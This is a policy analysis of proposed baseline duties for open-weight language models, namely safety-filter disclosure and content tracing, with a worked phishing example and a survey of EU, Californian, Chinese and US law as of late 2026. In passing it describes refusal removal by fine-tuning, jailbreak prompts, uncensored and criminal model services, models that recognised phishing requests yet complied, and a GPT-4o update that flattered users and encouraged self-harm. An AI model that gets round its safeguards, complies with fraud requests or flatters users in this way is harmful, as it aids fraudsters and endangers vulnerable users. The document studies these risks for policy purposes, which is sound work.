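# Mandatory safety baselines for open-weight language models: disclosing safety filters and tracing content

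## What the proposed baseline asks, and what changes when weights are public

A large language model generates text using billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others publish them, as Meta has done with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the company's help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best models with public weights only 6 to 12 months behind the best with private weights.

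Publishing a model's weights opens AI research to groups with less money and lets people use the model without handing their data to a third party, according to a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. But the developer can no longer see what people do with the model, or stop them. Some researchers and policymakers therefore want a baseline, a minimum set of safety duties that would bind every provider of a language model, open or closed, however capable the model. The two disputed duties are to disclose which safety filters a model has and to offer some way of tracing its output after misuse.

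### Developers, deployers and hosting platforms

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, run and modify. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that open source in the traditional sense also requires the materials to rebuild the system and the freedom to use and share it, and that a model labelled "open" may still come with restrictive licence terms. A critical essay in Tech Policy Press calls open-weight releases "unsecured".

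The developer trains the model and releases it, and the deployer runs it, for itself or for others. One company can be both. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, gives the example of Google, which built Gemini and also runs the Gemini chatbot. It contrasts this with Snap, whose My AI bot uses an OpenAI model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Because Snap's requests go to OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can refuse them. A company that builds the same bot on an open-weight model needs nothing from the developer once it has the model file. Neither does a person running the model on a laptop, who also counts as a deployer.

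Hosting platforms are the sites and cloud services that distribute model files or run models for customers. Hugging Face, the best known, distributes many of these files. Casper and colleagues note that such platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

### Four places for a safeguard

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to leave harmful material out of the training data. Based on recent studies, Casper and colleagues think this lasts best when the omission covers a whole technical field, and that it does little about general dispositions such as toxicity. But in an experiment they describe, a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when its prompt included the relevant textbook or paper.

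The developer also trains the model to decline certain requests. This learned refusal is part of the weights, so every copy includes it. But anyone who has the weights can often remove it with a short period of further training.

A safety filter is a separate program that screens what goes into the model or what comes out. One example is Llama Guard, which classifies both prompts and answers. The developer can publish a filter with the weights, and a deployer may install it, but the model runs without it. The same is true of built-in prompts, the instructions that a service places before every user's message. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the usual safeguards, including these, all fail against someone with full access to the model.

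The last place is the service itself, where a company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, existing copies would still work.

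After a download, the developer controls none of the four. Its choices about data and refusal stay in each copy as released until someone alters them. The deployer decides whether to use a filter, and monitoring falls to whoever runs the model, who may choose not to do it. A law that applies only to the developer can therefore regulate only what the developer does before release and what it can build into the file.

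### The two duties

The scope of the disclosure duty depends on what "filter" means. In the strict sense, a filter is a separate program, and a bare file of weights has none. A developer could publish the weights with a note saying "no safety filters" and fully comply, since the duty neither requires filters nor sets a standard for what they must do. A looser reading would include learned refusal and the filtering of training data, whose effects are part of the weights. Oddly, the strict reading would require open-weight developers to disclose filters, even though Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of safeguards particularly relevant to open-weight models because users can trivially disable them.

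Content tracing is any method that lets someone later link a text to the model, service or account that produced it. The main candidates are watermarks and generation logs. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text that a detector with the right key can find. A generation log is the deployer's record of what the model wrote, when, and for which account. A watermark ordinarily shows which model or service wrote a text, whereas a log can show which customer asked for it. Fraud investigators need to identify the customer.

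No known law or bill combines the duties to disclose safety filters and to trace content. The proposed baseline joins proposals that different people made separately. On disclosure, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, suggests that policymakers consider standards that would let outsiders assess a model's safety. It adds that the evidence it reviewed does not identify any universal threshold or mandatory "safety floor", which weakens the case for calling disclosure a baseline. On tracing, Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response*, a small organisation's submission to the US government, recommends watermarking to make outputs more traceable, in a passage that also deals with spam and phishing.

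Other documents mention both ideas without connecting them. A policy brief from MIT (2023) lists verifiable attribution, hard-to-remove watermarks and better guardrails among innovations that would make models safer, but the legal duty it proposes for every release, including downloadable models, is a risk assessment beforehand. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) urges regulators to mandate baseline standards of security, transparency and accountability, but for high-risk uses in cybersecurity, and it discusses content provenance separately.

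CSIS, a Washington think tank, uses "baseline" differently in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It finds an "emerging global baseline" in US state bills and foreign rules, made up of measures such as a written safety protocol. Those measures bind frontier developers, those building the most capable models, whereas the baseline discussed here would also bind developers of small models.

Some versions of the package join the two duties with "or", which makes tracing optional. Providers would presumably choose the easier duty, which for an open-weight developer is disclosure, in a short note saying "no safety filters". If the duties were joined with "and", the developer would also have to provide tracing, which it may not know how to build.

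### Three readings of "opt-in"

Proposals for tracing often soften it with the phrase "opt-in", which can refer to the choice of three different parties.

On one reading, developers choose whether to offer tracing. This fits poorly with the word "mandatory", and without some reward, tracing would depend on developers' goodwill. The developers least worried about misuse would be the most likely to stay out. A voluntary scheme can offer a reward, however. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by government certify frontier developers who volunteer, and that these developers in return gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models, which gives them a reason to join besides goodwill.

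On another reading, the developer must supply the tracing tool and the deployer decides whether to switch it on. Many watermarks would allow this, because they are added by the code that picks each word and do not change the weights. A hosting platform might well switch one on to protect its reputation or satisfy its business customers, but a criminal who runs the model himself will leave it off. This reading also assumes that the watermark can be switched off. With an in-weight watermark, which the weights themselves produce, the deployer can only keep the mark or try to remove it, unless the developer also publishes an unmarked version of the weights. In that case, anyone who wants to avoid tracing will download the unmarked version.

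The phrase can also mean that the end user consents to having the output traced. This protects ordinary people, since a tracing system aimed at fraudsters also covers private writing such as letters to a doctor. But fraudsters could refuse consent too, which would make tracing less useful against fraud. A service could prevent this by requiring consent to open an account, but users would then have little choice.

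### One phishing email on three kinds of machine

Suppose a fraudster wants an email that looks like a notice from a company's personnel department and sends staff to a fake login page. Phishing is common, and *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) cites the Anti-Phishing Working Group's count of over 1.13 million incidents in the second quarter of 2025. Writing such an email does not require a frontier model or specialist knowledge that a developer could leave out of the training data, because a good phishing email is mostly good office prose.

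**On a closed service**, the fraudster first has to get past the model's learned refusal and the filter. Either may stop him, though he has fair odds of getting past both. The Reuters special report *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes chatbots that helped reporters write phishing emails, and many of the older people who received them clicked. Anthropic told the reporters that phishing with its model Claude violates its usage policy, but the policy does not itself block such use. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found that crime syndicates were already using commercial providers' models. The service's advantage is that it can tighten the filter for every customer at once, even if it learns of the email a week later.

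Large providers began adding statistical watermarks to their text in August 2026, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). If the email carries a watermark, an investigator learns which company to approach. If that company has kept its generation log, it can search for the text and find the account. Without the watermark, the investigator would have to ask every provider in turn.

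Disclosure helps less with this particular email. Pang and colleagues observe that the companies behind the main moderation tools do not publish how they work, so disclosure would still tell outsiders something new, but fraudsters would read it too.

**If the fraudster rents access to an open-weight model** that a hosting platform runs, the platform is the deployer. It can do nearly everything that the closed service could, including screening prompts, keeping a log and watermarking the output. The developer can do none of this, and the platform could skip all of it without any technical obstacle. The developer's disclosure is useful here because a platform that knows the model comes without a filter knows that it has to add one.

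Mishra and colleagues built filters for this purpose that classify each prompt before it reaches the model and need no change to the model. Their best filter reached 98.27% accuracy on their own collection of 70,015 prompts. That figure probably overstates how well it would work against real fraudsters, who will phrase things differently and try again after a refusal. Two commercial models wrote the prompts from templates, and five open-weight models decided most of the labels by vote, so the score largely measures agreement with other models about model-written text.

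If a software company stands between the platform and the fraudster, knowledge of the model can get lost. Legal 500 warns that customers often do not know what an AI product contains, and that standard inventories of software components often omit models. A developer's published disclosure would be of little use to a buyer who does not know whose model the product uses.

The fraudster may instead rent a bare server and copy the weights onto it, which makes him the deployer. The cloud company has his payment details and a record of machine time, but usually no record of what the model wrote. He can run the model without a filter and with code that adds no watermark. Or he may buy access from one of the malicious vendors Pang and colleagues describe, who modify a model or wrap it in prompts that defeat its refusals. Such a vendor may keep a log, but investigators are unlikely to see it.

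A model running on a private computer lacks the cloud moderation, policy updates and rate limits of a commercial service, as Mishra and colleagues point out, so the only safeguard left is the refusal in its weights. They tested eight open models offline and found that models could recognise phishing requests and still comply with them. Models that identified phishing requests at rates of up to 96% produced the material from the same prompts, and attackers succeeded up to 98.5% of the time with scripts for fraudulent phone calls. These are the highest figures, not averages, but nobody had tampered with the models. A disclosure that such a model "detects phishing" could therefore be accurate and still mislead readers about whether it refuses to write phishing material.

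The fraudster keeps no log, or keeps one that he can delete. The privacy that NTIA counts as a benefit of open models also protects him. He can leave out any watermark that depends on the generation code, so the remaining option is a mark that the weights themselves produce. Pang and colleagues try to do this with a conditional tag designed for this situation. Before release, the developer trains the model to add a hidden mark whenever it writes a phishing email. In one of their versions, the mark is a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, after the word "Dear" or "Subject". A mail provider could then easily scan incoming messages for it.

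The tag's inventors say they built it for detection, not attribution. If it survives whatever the fraudster does to the model, it may keep the email out of somebody's inbox. An investigator who found it would learn at most which model wrote the email, and a popular release has millions of downloads a month.

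## What the law already requires of open-weight developers

As of December 2026, parts of both duties, disclosing safety filters and tracing content, are in force in the European Union, California and China, though no jurisdiction combines them in one rule. Most of these requirements do not cover a developer who publishes only the weights of a text model, usually because they apply to whoever offers a finished service. California's marking law also excludes text.

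### The EU's marking duty and the bare model

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages since. It distinguishes between AI systems, which are working products such as chatbots, and general-purpose AI models, which are the components underneath that can do many different tasks. Most large language models are general-purpose models.

Article 50(2) is the closest EU law comes to a tracing duty. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission adds that the technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. Article 50(2) does not require a particular method. A Polish news report, GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI.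 Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*, lists provenance metadata and watermarks among the options and notes exclusions for source code and for routine editing aids such as spelling correction.

The mark required by Article 50 only has to show that a machine made the text, not which model, company or customer was responsible. In practice, a watermark that only one company's key can detect will identify that company, but a shared mark meaning "AI-generated" would also satisfy the wording. Article 50 also has no requirement to keep generation logs, so it falls short of the content tracing that fraud investigators would want.

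The duty to mark generated text has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, gave systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to comply, so both old and new text generators must now mark their output. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force three days later. Its longer postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*.

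Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but not those that fall under Article 5, which lists banned practices, or Article 50. The Omnibus did not change this wording. A provider can offer a system for payment or free of charge, so a volunteer who publishes a free chatbot has the same marking duty as a company that sells one.

The developer of a bare model has a better argument, which does not depend on the licence. Article 50(2) binds providers of *systems*, and recital 97 of the Act (recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its reading) states that a model is not a system without further components, such as a user interface. A company that uploads only a file of weights is the provider of a general-purpose model and has duties as such, but on the plain reading it does not provide a system and does not have to mark anything. Recital 133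 supports this reading. It notes that marking can be built into the model to help the "downstream provider" of the system comply, which suggests that the legislators considered marking at the model level but did not require it.

Mondaq's legal summary says providers are primarily responsible for embedding the mark "at the model level". This is sound advice for a company that controls both model and product, but it goes further than the Article. GeekWeek is closer to the text when it says that software makers who build another firm's model into an app and offer it under their own name are responsible for that system.

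The duty to mark generated text can fall on people who may not expect it. A desktop program that loads downloaded weights and opens a chat window looks like a system, so its maker is arguably a provider, even if the program is free and maintained by volunteers. A developer that publishes weights and also runs its own chatbot has to mark the chatbot's text, while the same model's text on someone else's laptop may carry no mark. Recital 97 also counts API access as a way of placing a model on the market, so a hosting platform that rents out raw access could argue that it supplies only a model and that its customer, who builds the interface, must mark the text.

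The fraudster from the phishing example could fall under the Act himself if he assembles a system from downloaded weights and puts it into service for his own use, but he would ignore the duty this places on him.

The Commission has issued guidelines on Article 50, but sources disagree about when they became final. Mondaq reports that the Commission finalised them on 20 July 2026, while *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a note the law firm Paul Weiss wrote after the Omnibus appeared on 24 July, still calls them a draft. By December, *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), from the law firm Loyens & Loeff, was recommending them to clients as a working compliance tool. Guidelines cannot change who the Article binds, so a regulator wanting to reach bare weights would need a court to read "system" broadly, or an amendment.

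### What model developers must document

Article 53 is the closest the Act comes to a disclosure duty. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open-source models do not have to provide documentation to authorities or information to downstream companies, but the copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence that bars commercial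 use or caps the number of users does not qualify. Some popular open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama releases with their cap of 700 million monthly users, are therefore not exempt even though anyone can download them.

A model loses the exemption if it carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider must then meet all four requirements of Article 53. Under Article 55, the provider must also evaluate the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duty to protect against theft makes less sense when the developer plans to publish the weights.

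None of this requires developers to publish a list of their safety filters. The documentation annexes cover acceptable-use policies, architecture, training methods and energy consumption, among other things. Only the requirements for systemic-risk models also cover adversarial testing and "alignment and fine-tuning", which presumably includes learned refusal. That documentation goes to the authorities on request. The exemption also removes the requirement to inform downstream companies, which would benefit most from disclosure. Inspecting a model's weights does not show whether it will write a phishing email, though legislators seem to have assumed that anyone who can inspect the weights needs no documentation.

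The July 2025 guidelines leave a second gap. As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing learned refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who does this to a large open model and republishes it under a new name will usually owe no documentation.

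### The marking code, from draft to final text

Article 50(2) leaves the choice of technique open, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice that providers could follow. For open-weight models, the first draft, of 17 December 2025, called for marks encoded in the weights during training, which amounts to an in-weight watermark. This went beyond anything in the Act because it put the work on model developers. Whether such marks survive retraining is a separate question.

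For text, the first draft allowed logging or fingerprinting. A service that uses fingerprinting stores a short signature of each output and later compares suspicious text with the stored signatures. This was a sensible concession, because text often has no file to hold metadata and a short passage has few words in which to embed a watermark. But only companies that run their own models could use these methods, so an open-weight developer could comply only through the mark in the weights.

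The second draft followed in the spring of 2026. The Commission presented it as a simpler two-layer scheme of secured metadata and a watermark, with fingerprinting and logging optional. The change made little practical difference for open-weight text, because metadata is lost when someone copies the text into an email, and a deployer can still leave out the watermark.

The final EU Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content was published on 10 June 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, two drafts went out for consultation in the preceding six months. The code has one section for providers and one for deployers, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the whole code as voluntary. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code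 of Practice* (2026) summarises the providers' section as provenance requirements for those "offering generative AI systems". Article 50(2) of the AI Act binds the same group, so the section doesn't cover a model's developer unless that developer also offers a product.

The final Code binds only its signatories, so it gives no one a legal claim against a developer who has not signed and publishes unmarked weights. The drafters reworked the marking measures after December, so the first draft's request for marks in weights may no longer apply, even to signatories.

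The Code still matters to companies that offer systems. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance with Article 50. According to Loyens & Loeff, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have recognised it as an adequate tool. Signatories can rely on its measures, while companies that use another method must show that it meets the Article. The Code offers limited protection, because a recital of the Omnibus notes that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Omnibus also lets the Commission impose common marking rules if it finds the Code inadequate. This is the most likely way for a marking method to become compulsory, though the rules would still implement an Article written for systems.

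### The bans that depend on safeguards

Two new bans under Article 5 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

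These rules come closer than anything else in EU law to a compulsory safety baseline, because the lawfulness of a general-purpose product can depend on the quality of its safeguards. A provider breaks the rules if the system's intended purpose is to produce the material they cover, or if three conditions all hold: the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", a user can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. Deployers commit an offence only when they use a system in order to make the material.

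The Omnibus's examples of suitable measures include cleaning the training data, refusal training, runtime guardrails, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or reduce its likelihood enough. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm William Fry, infers that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its measures are adequate. This would affect anyone who releases an image model whose only protection is a licence forbidding abuse.

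Under Article 2(12), the bans also apply to open-source systems, and the legislators had such releases in mind. If users bypass the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A company running a web service can be expected to track and report misuse, but a developer whose weights people have already downloaded can do little more than publish a safer version and ask hosting platforms to replace the old one.

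How much the bans affect open-weight developers will depend on the meaning of "without requiring significant technical modification". If an hour of further training on a rented machine counts as significant, the developer is responsible only for the model as released. Otherwise, removing refusals this way becomes a foreseeable form of misuse, and few open image models would be legally safe to publish in the EU. The Omnibus does not define the phrase. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Developers who release only weights can also argue, as under Article 50, that the bans apply to systems and not to weights, though many image models come with the code needed to run them and so look more like finished products.

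The bans do not cover a model that only writes text. The ban on intimate material applies to images, video, audio and similar material, and the definition in the other ban comes from a 2011 directive on visual depictions and live performances. The phishing email therefore falls outside both. The bans are still a precedent, because the EU has now made some providers responsible for the quality of their safeguards, which a disclosure duty would not do. The developer of an image model could satisfy the strict disclosure duty with a note saying "no safety filters", but that note would be useful evidence against the developer under Article 5.

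National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the bans. On the first day, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the spread of "nudification" apps. Those companies distribute and advertise finished apps. The Brussels Times lists no request to a site whose main business is distributing model files.

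### California

California has two relevant statutes, one on marking and one on disclosure. The marking statute, SB 942 (the AI Transparency Act), passed in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for others in the supply chain.

SB 942 applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The producer must put a hidden disclosure in the content that contains the producer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The producer must also let users add a visible label and give the public a free tool that detects the hidden disclosure. This disclosure is more informative than the EU's minimum, because an investigator can learn which version of which system made the file and when. The tool may not reveal users' personal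 data, so it would not identify a customer.

But SB 942 requires marks only on images, video and audio, so it does not require a developer whose model produces only text to mark that text, however many people use the model.

Under the law, a company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This works where the licensor knows its licensees and can cut off their access. An open-weight developer could write the clause into its public licence, but it would rarely find out who had removed the ability, and revoking the licence would not delete copies already downloaded. It is also unclear how to count "monthly visitors or users" of a model that people download once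 and run in private.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 prohibits hosting platforms from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures in its content. It defines these platforms as sites or apps that make the source code or weights of such a system available for download by California residents. Unlike EU lawmakers, the California legislature wrote the rule with bare weights in mind and placed the duty on the distributor. Because the ban covers only knowing violations, it does not reach a platform that has not checked its uploads, and the statute does not spell out whether platforms must check. The disclosures apply to images, video and audio, so platforms can continue to distribute text models that do not mark their output.

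The disclosure statute, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Before or when they deploy a new model of this size, developers must publish a report with its release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. In addition, these larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

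SB 53 contains no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, which covers publishing the weights, so a very large open release needs the same report as a closed one. But the report need not list safety filters, and the safety framework the law requires concerns only catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could comply without mentioning fraud, and a developer of small models has no obligations under the law.

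### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which four government bodies issued in March 2025, have applied since 1 September 2025. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, supplies the technical details. The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

The Measures require two kinds of label. A visible label tells the reader that a machine generated the content. For text, it can be a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. A hidden label in the file's metadata records that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The Measures only encourage providers to add a digital watermark to the content itself. This is a weakness for text, because someone who copies a paragraph from a chat window into an email loses the metadata and can leave out the visible notice.

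The Measures also require a form of the generation log when a provider agrees to a user's request for content without the visible label. The provider must first make clear in its user agreement that the user is now responsible for labelling, and it must keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. Fraud investigators care most about which customer got the text, and this is the only one of these rules that requires a record of it. The rule applies only when someone asked for an unlabelled version.

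Other provisions cover more than the company that generates the content. Platforms that distribute content must check files for the hidden label and warn users when material is, or appears to be, synthetic. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling materials. No one may maliciously delete, forge or conceal the labels, or supply tools for doing so. In principle, this last rule applies even to a person who strips a label at home, whom neither Article 50 nor SB 942 explicitly covers.

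Open-weight developers mostly fall outside the Measures, for the same reason as in the EU. The duties fall on providers of online information services, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering a service to the public in China. Publishing weights is not obviously such a service. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must label its output, but if it publishes the weights of the underlying model, the Measures do not clearly require anything of the file. This uncertainty makes little difference abroad, where the law of the deployer's own country applies.

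### The United States federal level

No federal statute requires developers of open or closed models to disclose safety filters or mark text. General consumer-protection law can punish a false claim about safety but does not require anyone to make a claim. The White House's four-page National AI Policy Framework of March 2026 imposes no obligations, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

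In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme under which the US government can examine certain advanced models before release. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the government can examine them up to 30 days ahead. At a closed briefing on 4 August, officials told AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models.

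Press accounts differ on whose open-weight models would be exempt from US tests. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* led with Chinese models, while Xinhua reported that American ones were outside the review. Both are probably right, because CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) cites sources who said the programme covers only the most powerful closed models and excludes all open models "at least for now". All three outlets relied on unnamed sources, and the White House has not published the framework. Xinhua added that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

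The exemption came weeks after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model strong enough to shake investors' confidence in America's lead in AI. The Straits Times described the exemption as a setback for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

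Congress has not filled the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would require companies that train the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like SB 53, its coverage depends on a model's capability, so it would not apply to a small open model. The wider package it came from would also override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. The office of one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, named parts of SB 942 among those laws. If Congress passed both as drafted, California could lose some of its marking rules and come under a federal law on catastrophic risk.

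That outcome looks less likely since Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Another part of Congress has taken up open weights as a national security question. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Its chairmen compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying those companies' cheap network equipment after a 2012 warning, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions. The report's recommendations are not binding. One group, headed "Know What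 Is Running", has an aim close to that of the disclosure duty, but it starts from the buyer's need to know which model is inside a product.

### The rules side by side

The table lists the rules that bind, or could bind, developers of open-weight models in December 2026. "Disclosure" means disclosure of safeguards, to the public unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Disclosure | Tracing | Text covered? | Treatment of open weights | In force |
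|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | None | Machine-readable mark showing AI origin; no log | Yes | No open-source exemption, but binds providers of systems, so bare weights appear to fall outside | 2 August 2026; older systems from 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies; testing and alignment only at systemic risk | None | Yes | Open-source models exempt from this documentation unless they carry systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
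| EU marking code, final text | None binding | Marking and detection measures for signatories | Yes | Voluntary; addressed to providers of systems | Published 10 June 2026 |
| EU Omnibus bans, Article 5 | None, but a provider must be able to show adequate safeguards | None | No | Open-source systems included; corrective measures take account of how the provider released the system | 2 December 2026 |
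| California SB 942, as amended by AB 853 | None | Hidden mark naming provider, system and version | No | Licensees bound by contract; hosting platforms may not knowingly offer systems that omit the mark | 2 August 2026; hosting platforms from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Public report on each frontier model; risk framework from large developers | None | Yes | Included above 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 |
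| China's labelling measures | None | Visible and hidden labels; six-month logs where a user asks for unlabelled output | Yes | Binds service providers; publishing weights alone appears to fall outside | 1 September 2025 |
| US federal testing programme | None to the public; voluntary access for the government | None | Not a marking rule | Excluded for now | Explained to companies on 4 August 2026 |

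## The case for binding every provider, open developers included

Most current laws don't cover a developer who publishes only the weights of a text model. People who want a baseline for every provider think this gap undermines the other rules, because a fraudster refused by a closed service can download an open model instead. Dario Amodei, who wants government reviews for both kinds of model, heads a company that sells access to closed ones and would benefit if its open competitors faced the same requirements. His interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

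### Misuse can move to open models

Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, compared public rankings of models and found open models improving at least as fast as closed ones, so the harm people can do with open models is growing too. They also counted the prohibitions in developers' usage policies. Open developers averaged slightly fewer prohibitions on malicious and illegal activities than closed developers (4.46 against 5.23), but they had more prohibitions on high-risk uses, including threats to national security.

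In *AI Goes Off the Grid*, Sokhansanj (2025) writes that governments make rules for companies that run data centres, while people can now run capable models on laptops that no official can see. A peer-reviewed version of the preprint came out in July 2025 as *Local AI Governance*. Sokhansanj does not conclude that the law should bind everyone, but people who argue that it should rely on the same premise.

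In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues collected 212 malicious services and projects that ran on language models between February and September 2023. Fourteen were commercial services on underground markets, and the other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where anyone can publish a chatbot. About 93% could produce malicious code, and 42% could write phishing emails.

Only three of the 212 projects ran on an open-weight model that Lin and colleagues could identify. One was FreedomGPT, a service that used an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, meaning one that does not refuse harmful requests. The other two were FlowGPT projects. The rest used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, usually with a jailbreak prompt, which is text written to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers never obtained five of the commercial services, including WormGPT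 and FraudGPT, which they paid for but did not receive. Neumann and Jones cite those two as examples of criminals retraining open models.

The criminals in this sample mostly misused closed services, but later events give the displacement argument more support. In January 2024 OpenAI retired two old models, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which relied on them, stopped working. FreedomGPT was still running in March, as were three services that relied on jailbreak prompts. Nobody can retire a downloaded model, so a vendor who has lost a product this way has a good reason to build the next one on open weights.

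*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. It also found 52 web applications and 229 GitHub programs that used such models, and 32 related listings on three underground forums. Experienced forum members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT.

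These figures are not comparable with the 212 because the 11,598 are models rather than services. They also include Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model with over 19 million downloads that was released without safeguards. Many of the applications offer erotic role-play or unfiltered chat rather than fraud. Because the team searched only for uncensored models, it could not measure whether criminals had moved away from closed services. The two studies show that open models are an easy alternative, but not that rules for closed services have pushed anyone towards them.

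Extending the duty to open developers keeps fraudsters from switching to open models only if it makes those models less useful to them. Disclosing a model's safety filters does not do that, and neither does providing a tracing tool that a fraudster can choose not to use.

### Safeguards that most people leave on

Some supporters accept that experts can remove a safeguard but expect most people to run a model unmodified. In 2024, the Center for American Progress reviewed the policies of six developers, including Meta. All six offered safety tools, but only Microsoft made customers apply before they could weaken its monitoring. The think tank wants developers to turn these tools on by default and require their use, since a tool has no effect if the deployer never turns it on. It was writing mainly about access through an API, where the developer can enforce such a rule, while an open-weight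 developer can only set the defaults.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, written after the non-profit's April 2024 workshop with GitHub, separates deliberate misuse from reckless use by people who are misguided or uninformed. The non-profit wants product-safety rules to address both. Safety defaults are much better suited to preventing reckless use, because a careless deployer has no wish to get around them.

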